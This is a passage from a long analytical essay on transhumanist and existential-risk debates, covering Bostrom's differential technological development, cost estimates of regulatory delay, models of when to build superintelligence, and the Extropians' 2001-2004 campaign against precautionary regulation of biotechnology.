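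His other argument depends on his definition of an existential disaster, which includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential. He counts becoming posthuman as part of that potential, so a world that gave up advanced technology forever would have suffered such a disaster even if everyone in it lived comfortably. Joy, who wanted people to remain human, would not have accepted this. The argument also gives no reason to oppose a temporary halt.

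Bostrom proposes "differential technological development" instead of a ban. This means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In the earlier example, a dangerous replicator is 20 years away and the defence 30, so people are exposed for 10 years. Max More would have accelerated both, whereas Bostrom would slow the replicator and speed up the defence. If export controls delay the replicator by 4 years and funding brings the defence forward by 6, both arrive in year 24 and the exposure disappears. Unlike a ban, which would have to hold forever, the controls need to hold for only 4 years.

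The same reasoning led Bostrom to want superintelligence early. He argued that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could help them deal with the other risks, for instance by designing defences against nanomachines. Advanced nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so he thought superintelligence should come first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on that argument's assumption that the superintelligence would be on people's side. He was 21 when he joined a panel on friendly superintelligence at Extro-5. List members were also discussing a "sysop", a superintelligence that would run the world as a system operator runs a computer network. In August 2001 the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg objected that the sysop, like Joy's plan for relinquishment, was attractive because it was easy to state. He argued that Joy's plan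 could not work in practice and that the sysop merely hid "all the enormous complexity inside the system".

Bostrom differed most clearly from the Extropians in accepting the use of force. He imagines a leading laboratory building the first general assembler when designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet and no defence exists. Responsible countries would agree to monitor assemblers and temporarily restrict their use. If a country refused and persuasion failed, he thinks a powerful state or coalition would have to threaten or use force, even if that country had not attacked anyone. He considers going ahead without adequate regulation a form of aggression, because it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing a few nuclear missiles in random directions.

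Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb for setting priorities was to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. He developed the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* the following year. Max More, by contrast, had called mere survival inadequate.

### The camps compared

| | Libertarian (Burch, Bailey) | Democratic (Hughes) | Existential-risk (Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of catastrophe | Accidents will happen, but people can repair the damage; no figure | Real, and serious even if unlikely; no figure | At least 25 percent |
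| Who should decide | Individuals, buyers and owners | Democratic governments, acting through global agencies | Cooperating states, or a powerful state or coalition in an emergency |
| What to restrain | Above all, the power to forbid | Dangerous uses, laboratories, equipment and some publications | The most dangerous technologies, until defences are ready |
| Trust in markets | High | Low where protection has no paying customers | Limited, since commercial demand defeats bans |
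| Trust in states | Low | Fairly high, if they are open and democratic | Mixed; they may prevent extinction or end progress permanently |

Hughes and Bostrom both mention a case that shows what the differences mean in practice. Australian researchers were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They altered mousepox and accidentally made a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The researchers soon published the result.

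On Bailey's principles, the researchers were right to publish, since other scientists could then look for remedies. Under Hughes's rules, the paper would have gone to a national or international authority, which might have removed the details of the alteration. Bostrom would put money into vaccines, antiviral drugs and detectors at once, and try to delay the spread of the technique. Hughes and Bostrom could easily support each other's measures. Neither would have stopped research on pest control, whereas a strict relinquishment of genetic engineering would have.

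Hughes's best objection to the libertarians is that private firms will not pay for the defences on which everyone's safety depends, because no company can earn much by preventing a catastrophe that may never happen. He points out that few drug companies worked on the infections that kill most people in poor countries, because the patients could not pay. Even Project BioShield, a multibillion-dollar American programme to buy treatments for biological attacks, had trouble attracting drug firms. A libertarian could answer that BioShield was a government programme, and that firms stayed away because the government would be almost their only customer. That is a fair criticism of the programme's design, but it leaves the defences without another buyer. Hughes's proposed tax on companies that profit from risky technologies would at least raise the money.

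Libertarians argue persuasively that an agency able to inspect every laboratory, censor scientific papers and call in armies would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that companies and governments would compete to control it. Hughes admits that corporations already have too much influence over the international body that sets food standards. He answers that open societies make surveillance easier, because unions, campaigners and journalists expose dangers that a dictatorship would hide. This helps in democracies, but his agencies would also have to operate in countries without such groups.

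His reply to the fear that regulation would stifle science is more convincing. Most twentieth-century innovation, he says, came from large academic, corporate and military laboratories that worked under regulation, not from "unregulated" inventors in garages. Yet he justifies intrusive inspections by saying that dangerous work no longer needs a large facility. Both claims can be true if large laboratories make the discoveries and small ones copy them. Regulating the large laboratories would then be fairly easy and would delay the spread of dangerous work, but the small ones would be hard to regulate later.

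Bostrom shares some of the libertarians' fear. His list of disasters includes a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to end progress forever, and another that realises only a small part of what a posthuman future could offer. Yet he considers surveillance a technology worth pursuing because it makes regulation enforceable. Someone like Burch would see this as building the tools for one catastrophe to avoid another. Bostrom implies that sudden extinction is the much more likely catastrophe, but he gives little evidence for this estimate.

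Bailey's 2001 articles contain no good answer to Bostrom's objection to the libertarians, which is that nobody learns from extinction. Bailey could have replied that very few technologies can cause extinction, so a rule designed for those few should not govern the rest. He would have been right, but he would still have agreed with Bostrom about the dangerous few.

Bostrom's proposal for pre-emptive force looks worse because it came shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration justified the invasion partly by citing Iraq's lack of cooperation with weapons inspectors, and Hughes notes that the mobile biological laboratories it described did not exist. A state allowed to attack on its own judgment may be mistaken about a threat or pretend that one exists. Bostrom had set strict conditions, including a high probability of catastrophe and no more force than necessary, but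 the state that wanted to attack would also decide whether they were met. Hughes would give that decision to an international body, which is safer but works only if the body can act.

Differential technological development also requires people to know in advance which technologies are dangerous. Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that continued technological development under present conditions is likely to devastate civilisation. In response, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed a "metatechnological map", similar to the technology tree in a strategy game, to show where the dangerous inventions lie. Nobody had such a map in 2002. Foresight's engineers could plan for replicators because Drexler had described them, but the mousepox researchers came upon a danger while looking for a contraceptive.

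Hughes worried about the psychology of all the camps. In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, he argues that utopian thinking can lead people to ignore catastrophic risks, that apocalyptic thinking can lead them to exaggerate those risks, and that both can make people fatalistic about reducing them. This is useful advice for someone estimating a risk, but it cannot show which estimates are wrong, because a gloomy person may still be right about nanotechnology.

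### Slowing AI

The camps now disagree mainly about AI, and their old positions do not reliably predict who wants to slow it. The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco, who met More on the Extropian list in the late 1990s, thought the list's timelines were unrealistic then. In his introduction to Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More*, he says the AI revolution has made him far more optimistic about rapid progress.

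When Hughes spoke to David Orban about AI, he still put his hopes in international institutions, and said they needed to be stronger to deal with existential risks. The central task in a set of technoprogressive principles on the blog dw2 is to ensure that people's capacity to coordinate keeps pace with their technology. Governments could attempt this by strengthening institutions, slowing the technology, or both.

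Yudkowsky has moved furthest, coming to support relinquishment for one technology, superintelligence. In a 2008 essay, *Raised in Technophilia*, he looked back critically on his childhood assumption that new technology nearly always does more good than harm. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, backed by force if necessary.

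Bostrom reached a different conclusion in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considered only the interests of people now alive, who will otherwise die of age or disease, and found that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

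## Deaths from delay as a moral argument

The transhumanists' most emotive argument for speed was that people die waiting for new technologies. The Extropians concluded that whoever delays a life-saving technology is partly morally responsible for the resulting deaths. If they were right, caution is not automatically the safe choice, and anyone who asks for it has to show that it prevents more deaths than it causes.

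### From "serial extinction" to the Dragon-Tyrant

More made the argument in the essay that Extropy Institute published in May 2000. Joy feared the extinction of humanity, and More replied that he saw it happening every day, "one by one". He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that people excuse because it has always been with them. He wrote that people cry out when many die suddenly but rarely notice the steady loss of single lives, and that crowds protested against modified crops but never demonstrated for faster research on ageing. He said that holding back the technologies Joy feared would be "unforgivable lassitude and complicity in the face of entropy and death".

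The phrase "serial extinction" conflates individual deaths with the extinction of humanity. When people die one at a time, their children, knowledge and institutions carry on, whereas extinction ends those too. The two losses are equivalent only if nothing matters except the lives of people who already exist.

Robert Bradbury was harsher at Extro-5 in June 2001. Angelica reports that during questions he said the "blood of billions of people" was on the hands of those who opposed the new technologies. He asked them, "what if you're wrong?", and the audience applauded. About 55 million people died in 2001, and at that rate two billion deaths would take about 36 years. Bradbury's "billions" is therefore accurate only if the new technologies would prevent every death and opponents delay them for more than a generation.

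Others estimated the death toll. In a 2002 lecture called "Death Is an Outrage", Robert Freitas attributed about 52 million of the previous year's 55 million deaths to natural causes. The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey usually cited 100,000 deaths a day from ageing, or about 36 million a year. De Grey's figure is lower because Freitas also included infections and everything else that medicine might one day prevent.

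By 2004 the argument had become linked to More's new principle, under which lost opportunities count against a restriction. *The Proactionary Principle*, a note on the longevity advocacy website Fight Aging!, equated precaution with relinquishment and held that it leads to "millions of avoidable deaths from disease and aging".

The best-known version is Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, published in the Journal of Medical Ethics in 2005. It describes a kingdom that sends a dragon, which stands for ageing, ten thousand people to eat every day, and later eighty thousand. The king comes to worry less about the deaths than about the logistics, and builds a railway that delivers a trainload of victims every twenty minutes. His subjects eventually kill the dragon with a missile, and he regrets that they did not start sooner.

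The fable is effective against the view that ageing is acceptable because it is normal. It is less effective against Joy's argument because nobody in the story fears that the weapon could destroy the whole kingdom, even though a stray missile hits a hospital during the tests and kills hundreds of people.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The technology would work, so that people who would otherwise die would live.
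2. Restraint delays it.
3. Failing to save people is as bad as killing them, or nearly so.
4. The safety that restraint brings does not outweigh the lives lost by waiting.

It follows that people who impose or demand restraint share responsibility for the deaths.

De Grey was unusually specific about the first premise. In a comment on Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on TransVision 2004*, he gave himself a 90 percent chance of success in mice with $100 million a year for ten years. After that, with practically unlimited money, he saw a 50 percent chance of doing the same in humans within another 15 years. Together, these give a 45 percent chance of a human treatment within 25 years, given that funding, and he was one of the field's optimists. Biologists have since learned a good deal about ageing in animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a defence of efforts to extend human life, mentions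 that silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. But by late 2026 no treatment stopped ageing in people.

Some critics doubt that an ageless existence would be a benefit. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* argues that people cannot know whether such an existence would be better or worse than their own, so it is not rational to dedicate themselves to achieving it. This argument is a stronger reason against forcing an ageless existence on anyone than for withholding a treatment from a sick person who wants it.

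The second premise is hard to prove. The same 2004 report includes the blogger's view that heart disease was "already close to being dealt with" and that the remaining hurdles were "largely regulatory and commercial". More than twenty years later, heart disease is still the world's leading cause of death. If the main obstacle was that the treatments did not work well enough, regulators were to blame for few of those deaths. Joy is even harder to blame, since no government adopted his proposal.

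The usual reference for the third premise is a pair of cases that the philosopher James Rachels published in 1975. In one, a man drowns a child for an inheritance. In the other, a man with the same motive finds a child drowning and watches without helping. Most people think the second man is about as bad as the first. But both men want the child dead, while Joy and a drug regulator do not want anyone dead, so the cases do not show that killing and letting die are equally bad when the motives are decent.

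The Extropians had a better argument available. A government that bans a treatment stops others from saving people, which goes beyond failing to save them itself. It resembles a man who holds back a lifeguard, and most people would blame him for the drowning. The argument is much weaker against people who only argue for a ban, and it barely applies to people who decline to pay for research. More's word "lassitude" would cover this last group, which includes nearly everyone.

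If the lifeguard's boat might run over other swimmers, the man who holds him back is protecting people who never agreed to the risk. Similarly, a developer who causes a catastrophe has killed people, on any view of the difference between killing and letting die. Anyone who rejects the third premise therefore has a further reason for restraint, and anyone who accepts it still has to compare the number of deaths from delay with the number a catastrophe might cause.

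### What delays have cost

Most of the evidence comes from drug regulation. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and stopped approving applications automatically when officials did not object in time. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman used the pre-1962 relation between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict that companies would have introduced about 40 a year under the old law. The actual number was about 16. He found little sign that the missing drugs were mainly useless, and estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

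Peltzman's method attributes the whole shortfall to the law, although the easier discoveries may have run out. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, where regulation was looser. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. American regulation could account for the remaining factor of roughly two, which is still a large effect but much smaller than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests.

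Delaying a drug can also protect patients from harm. British doctors prescribed the heart drug practolol in the early 1970s, when American doctors could not, and it turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings.

From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 life-years. They put the harm at 56,000 life-years at most, assuming that the policy caused all the damage from drugs that the agency approved in those years and later had to withdraw. By these estimates, the policy saved at least twice as many life-years as it lost. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, a finding the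 agency disputed. Hiring more reviewers may therefore be a better way to speed up approval than hurrying the existing ones.

Thalidomide is the classic case in favor of delay. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative, already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety. While she waited, doctors in Europe and Australia connected the drug with severe birth defects, and the German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961. It had harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died in infancy. The United States had fewer than twenty known cases, mostly from samples the company had given to doctors, but would have had more than 10,000 at West Germany's rate.

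The delay did very little harm, since other sedatives were available. It also worked because people elsewhere were taking the drug, and Kelsey would have learned much less if every country had waited. Congress passed the stricter rules of 1962 largely because of thalidomide, but Kelsey acted under the older law, so the case is not evidence that the new rules did more good than harm.

The most-cited estimate of losses from delaying a technology opposed on precautionary grounds concerns Golden Rice, the vitamin A crop that even Joy thought was probably a good thing. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman published it in 2014. They treated approval as an irreversible decision under uncertainty, in which a government waits until the expected benefits exceed the perceived costs by a sufficient margin. Since India had not approved the rice despite its health benefits, they inferred that the government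 must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year. They estimated that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade.

That figure of 1.4 million would represent about 23,000 deaths if all of it came from small children who would each have lived another 60 years, but part of the burden of vitamin A deficiency is blindness and illness.

The main objection is to the second premise. Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that the rice was available from the early 2000s, but the version announced in 2000 contained very little of the nutrient, and a much richer one followed only in 2005. The anthropologists Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was still not ready and that activists had done little to delay it. In 2017 Indian researchers reported that breeding one version into a popular local variety produced stunted, low-yielding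 plants, because the inserted gene had disrupted one of the plant's own. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, blamed regulation for much of the delay, and it may well have slowed the breeding too. But if the rice would have reached farmers late anyway, opponents are responsible for only part of the 1.4 million life-years, and nobody has established how large a part.

### A year's delay against the risk of extinction

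None of these cases involved a danger to everyone. For the technologies Joy feared, the fourth premise depends on how much a delay reduces the risk of extinction.

INED's *All countries*, which uses United Nations projections, gives a world population of 8.30 billion in 2026 and a death rate of 7.7 per thousand, or about 64 million deaths a year. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu 2023, with figures updated to 2025) gives 63 million deaths among 8.2 billion people, which is the same rate.

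Suppose a technology would end all deaths but might also kill everyone when it arrives. If it is delayed by a year, 0.77 percent of the people now alive will die waiting. For everyone now alive as a group, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.77 percentage points. The exact threshold is slightly lower, because those who die waiting might have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the initial risk is 20 percent, those people lose only an 80 percent chance of survival, and the threshold is 0.62 points.

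Few technologies would end all deaths. The next table shows the simpler threshold for those that would prevent only some, using de Grey's estimate that ageing causes about two thirds of deaths.

| What the technology would do | Deaths it would prevent each year | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| End all deaths | 64 million | 0.77 points |
| End deaths from ageing | 43 million | 0.51 points |
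| End deaths from ageing for half of the world | 21 million | 0.26 points |
| The same, with a 20 percent chance of working | 4 million on average | 0.05 points |

Counting deaths also overstates the benefit of a treatment that only postpones them. Suppose it gives ten more years to each person who would have died. A year's delay then loses 640 million life-years. Extinction would take from each living person the 40 years or so they have left on average, plus the extra ten, or about 415 billion life-years in total. By this measure, the delay is justified if it cuts the risk of extinction by just 0.15 percentage points.

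Longer delays lead to more deaths. If a pause halved a 20 percent risk, people now alive would gain from it as long as it lasted no more than about 14 years, even with a technology that would end all deaths. If such a technology were permanently banned, all of them would eventually die. The argument is therefore much stronger against Joy's relinquishment, if he meant it to be permanent, than against a temporary halt that makes the technology safer.

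### Counting people who do not exist yet

The balance changes completely if future people count as much as present ones. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like the strongest possible case for haste. Our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

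He then draws the opposite conclusion, that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically delay settlement by only years or decades. Losing a decade from a billion years of settlement hardly matters, but extinction would lose all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about one part in a billion. That threshold is nearly eight million times lower than the one for people now alive and a technology that would end all deaths.

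This applies to a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, whoever lives them. Bostrom also considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist or will come to exist anyway. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, and it also matters whether people now alive survive long enough to enjoy the new technology. Such a utilitarian therefore has to balance speed against safety. More's phrase "serial extinction" makes sense on this second view but is badly misleading on the first.

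Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that the first view also implies reducing existential risk "even at extreme cost to the present generation", which makes it unsuitable as a guide for democratic governments. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Models of the choice for AI

Economists and philosophers have recently applied the same comparison to AI, and people like the investor Marc Andreessen have revived the charge that delaying it causes deaths.

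In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a choice between annual economic growth of 2 percent without advanced AI and 10 percent with it, but with a one-time risk that everyone dies. If the value of extra consumption falls fairly quickly as people get richer, society should accept a risk of at most 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent, because people soon have enough goods, whereas longer lives and the risk of extinction are measured "in the same units".

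Concern for future generations can raise the limit further. In a version of the model where AI brings unlimited consumption, halves mortality and the future is hardly discounted, the acceptable risk exceeds 90 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. The conclusion differs from that of *Astronomical Waste* because Jones compares using AI with never using it, while Bostrom compares using a technology now with using it later. If waiting is possible, future generations can have both safety and longer lives. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. He also notes that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and that many people would consider extinction worse.

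Society can also pay for safety directly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the American agencies' figure of $10 million per life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. He finds that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year is justified in most of his scenarios, after allowing for the chance that the money achieves little and without counting future generations. So valuing present lives highly, as More did, supports a large safety programme as well as fast development.

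*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2026 paper, considers only people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could let everyone keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives people more years on average as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

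Waiting changes the answer when research makes the launch safer. These are some of the best waiting times that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives for its basic model:

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
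| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

One assumption makes these waits too short. Bostrom assumes that a constant 2.5 percent of people die each year, which gives them 40 more years on average. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during a short wait than the model implies. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 2 points. In Bostrom's model, deaths during that year offset about 2 points, so there is little reason to wait longer. At the actual death rate, they offset about 0.6 points. Using that rate in his formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because death rates rise as people age.

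The best wait also depends on how much people value years in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, it rises from zero to 29 years when the initial risk is 50 percent and safety progress is slow. The brief pause before deployment that Bostrom favours comes from his more detailed models, in which researchers learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, but whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Bostrom recognises that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and he argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours speed. That may be a good argument for a legitimate public decision, but it does not entitle a company to decide for a healthy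 child.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already described a related danger. A risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to accept a higher one. Spreading safety techniques might then encourage them to launch AGI sooner, and would not always reduce the overall risk.

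The mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he writes that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. The model is meant to serve the interests of existing people like him, but he evidently thinks the risk is too high even for them.

Bostrom does not present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a complete case for haste. In the online discussion of the paper, he apparently told a critic that he would not call its focus on existing people correct or endorse it all things considered. His practical objections to a pause include those More and Kurzweil raised against relinquishment, and he adds that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban.

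He also says the case for haste would be weaker if ordinary medicine were going to cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Most people now alive could then wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence, and no more of them would die during the wait than die in less than ten years at present death rates. Faster research on ageing, which More demanded in 2000 as an answer to Joy, would thus greatly reduce the deaths caused by following Joy's advice about the more dangerous machines.

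## From counter-campaign to the Vital Progress Summit, 2001 to 2004

In May 2000 Max More was responding to an essay by the engineer Bill Joy. By May 2004 he had drafted the proactionary principle, which never mentions Joy and opposes the precautionary principle, a rule of environmental law. The change began at Extro-5, Extropy Institute's fifth conference, which met in San Jose from 15 to 17 June 2001.

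### Extro-5 and the Progress Action Coalition

Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* describes Extro-5 as part of a "developing strategy to mount a cultural counter-offensive". The organisers attributed some of the hostility to new technology to lack of knowledge, and promised to listen to people mystified by biotechnology. They thought the rest came from "well-organized, principled opponents". They quoted a bioethicist who wanted to make longevity research "socially despicable", and Prince Charles, who thought the genetic engineering of food trespassed on God's territory. They also wrote, without giving a source, that Joy had recently suggested an end to altering genes, even when the alteration might save a child from incurable cancer. That position goes well beyond Joy's Wired essay, in which he had accepted golden rice.

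Joy was still the opponent the speakers knew best. Kurzweil said in his keynote that he had opened one debate with Joy by reading out a fake press release. In it, Joy's employer announced that it would stop offering faster computers and better software because they would lead to the destruction of the human race. Kurzweil argued that nobody can keep the good technologies and give up the dangerous ones, because "they are the same ones".

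Bailey sat on the last panel, "Overcoming Resistance from Bioconservatives and Technophobes", as "the Journalistic Critic" and reported on it in Reason's *Live from Extro-5* (2001). The panellists named Greenpeace, the Council for Responsible Genetics, the Rural Advancement Foundation International and the foundation run by Jeremy Rifkin, a veteran campaigner against genetic engineering. They also named the hundred or so groups behind the Turning Point Project, which had bought full-page newspaper advertisements against genetic engineering and economic globalisation. Bailey then asked which of the roughly 150 participants had heard of the precautionary principle, and fewer than 10 raised their hands.

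That show of hands is good evidence that most Extropians had not been arguing against precaution in the 1990s, whatever they thought of environmentalists. Bailey had been attacking the precautionary principle in print since 1999, and he seems to have done more than anyone to make it the movement's main target.

He presented the principle in its strongest form. Angelica quotes him reciting the Wingspread wording and summing it up as "regulate first and ask questions later". By his own account, he also told the audience that regulators would have to approve every new technology as "socially necessary". That test is not in the Wingspread Statement. It resembles Jeff Howard's proposals, which Bailey had criticised in 1999 and the Wingspread group had not adopted. Hardly anyone in the room knew the principle, so few could have noticed the difference.

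During the panel Natasha Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act, which was to unite groups that favoured rapid technological progress. Its intended opponents included Joy, Greenpeace, Rifkin's foundation, the Green party and the people then protesting at a biotechnology meeting in San Diego. She showed some of the Turning Point advertisements and called them full of "hyperbole and miscalculations".

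Her tone was milder in an interview with Angelica. She said that opponents had concerns that needed an answer, including corporate takeover, genetically modified food, environmental toxins and who would control people's genetic future. Others at the conference were less diplomatic. The medical director of the cryonics organisation Alcor, a psychiatrist, advised the opponents to get therapy. Pro-Act seems to have achieved little, and Extropy Institute left it out of its 2006 list of main initiatives.

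Grouping Joy with Greenpeace made sense for a coalition that needed a common enemy, but it obscured his argument. Joy's case rested on the dangers of self-copying machines and organisms, and he did not argue that uncertainty in general is a reason to stop. Rebutting the precautionary principle therefore might not address his concerns.

### Cloning and stem cells

Bailey's example of the new opposition was the *Human Cloning Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2001), which Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, and Bart Stupak, a Democrat, had introduced in April. Bailey told the audience that both environmental activists and anti-abortion campaigners were supporting it. ProPublica lists 129 cosponsors for the bill, 22 of them Democrats (*Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001*).

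To clone a person, scientists would put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg and let it grow into an embryo. They could then place the embryo in a womb or take its stem cells, which might one day replace a patient's damaged tissue. Weldon's bill would have made both uses a crime. It would not have stopped research on stem cells from other embryos, such as those left over from fertility treatment.

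The day before Extro-5 opened, James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a narrower rival bill with cosponsors from both parties. According to BioCentury's *New anti-cloning bill introduced* (2001), it would have banned cloning only where someone intended to start a pregnancy. The House rejected this approach by 249 to 178, as Relias Media's *Congress shuts door on cloning, but don't lock it just yet* reports. On 31 July 2001, the House passed a revised version of Weldon's bill by 265 to 162. The American Society for Cell Biology's *House Votes to Criminalize Cloning* reports penalties of up to ten years in prison and civil fines starting at $1 million. The bill would also have banned imports of products made from cloned embryos, so American patients could not have used such treatments from abroad.

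The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, sided with Greenwood on research. Their panel concluded that scientists should be free to make stem cells by cloning because of the potential for new therapies (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The Senate never passed Weldon's ban. The House approved another in February 2003 by 241 to 155, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Approves Ban on Human Cloning*, but the Senate did not pass that one either.

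In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. In November he created the President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory body chaired by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass. Burch had already singled Kass out at Extro-5 for opposing cloning because of an "irrational 'moral disgust'". In 2002 a majority of the Council recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning for research.

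The Extropians had more reason for alarm than in 2000. No government had taken up Joy's proposal, but one house of Congress had voted twice to make a kind of medical research punishable by prison.

### What "Beyond Therapy" argued

The President's Council on Bioethics next targeted enhancement. *Beyond Therapy*, published in October 2003 after more than sixteen months of work, is about healthy people who use biotechnology to get better children, superior performance, ageless bodies or happy souls. The Council considered only voluntary and well-meant uses, leaving out bioterrorism and population control. It wrote that it was not condemning biotechnology, and it "eagerly" embraced the use of biotechnology against illness.

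The Council began with familiar worries about safety, fairness, equal access and freedom, and treated them even-handedly. Enhancements might first go to the rich and widen the gap between classes, but prices usually fall, and the poor might end up better off than before. Nobody need be forced to use a drug, but if most children took one to improve their memories, parents who refused it might look neglectful.

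The Council thought that deeper objections would remain even if a technology was safe, fair and freely chosen. One was hubris, the failure to see that people's talents are partly a gift. The Council conceded that nature's gifts include smallpox and cancer, so respect for what is given is not enough to decide what to leave alone. It also objected to the means, because people who confront fearful things can understand how this might make them braver, while a pill works without their understanding, and "a drug that induces fearlessness does not produce courage". People who owed their moods and achievements to such interventions might lose their sense of identity. Finally, the Council thought the goals themselves might be mistaken.

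The argument about ageless bodies mattered most to the Extropians. The Council admitted that it is hard to object when one person chooses thirty more healthy years, but asked what would happen if everyone did. The old would have little reason to make way for the young, young people might take longer to grow up, and people who saw no end to their lives might live less seriously. If so, everyone could lose more from the combined effect than they gained from their own extra years.

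The Council offered this only as a possibility. The members wrote that, if it was right, trying to stay young might turn out to be "a distraction and a deformation". The Kurzweil Library's *Bush's Advisers on Biotechnology Express Concern on Its Use* (2003), a short news item based on a New York Times report, quotes that phrase without the condition.

The argument about generations is a weak case against longer lives. It rests on guesses about how people would behave, and the Council acknowledged that the effects were an empirical question. If older people did hold on to the best jobs, fixed terms of office would be a far less harmful remedy than letting them die. The Council also did not compare any of these harms with the number of deaths that treatments for ageing might prevent.

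Extropy Institute called the report "ultraconservative". The word may fairly describe the report's reverence for the natural life cycle, but the Council proposes no ban in its concluding chapter. It also says there that people will learn where the boundaries lie "only as a result of lived experience", which is close to what Wildavsky and More had said about trial and error.

The precautionary principle appears once in that chapter. The Council wrote that environmentalists had urged people to go slowly with nature, and that the same advice applied to the human body and mind, which are complex products of evolution. But it also wrote that the bigger ethical issues "have little to do with safety".

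By late 2003 the campaign therefore had several opponents who objected to different things:

| Opponent | Objection | What they wanted | Would evidence of safety answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Self-copying technologies could kill everyone | An end to some lines of research | In principle, but he doubted that any defence would be safe |
| Wingspread group | Unproven harm to health or the environment | Proof from the innovator and a review of alternatives | Largely |
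| Backers of the cloning ban | Making human embryos by cloning | Criminal penalties | No, at least for opponents of using embryos in research |
| President's Council on Bioethics | Enhancement that works might make lives shallower | Reflection and public debate | No |

### Two weeks online

On 14 February 2004 Extropy Institute (2004) announced the Vital Progress Summit in a press release that also went out to an online art community under the heading "Artists for Smart Biotechnology!". The summit was meant to counter both *Beyond Therapy* and the use of the precautionary principle as a "rallying point" against biotechnology. Vita-More, by then the institute's president, chaired it. She said that no one had the right to tell her she must "go into old age crippled or senile".

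The Council had not told anyone that. It had doubts about extra years of youth, but it welcomed stem-cell treatments for Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries, and its praise of the natural life cycle expressly excluded "years of painful or degraded old age".

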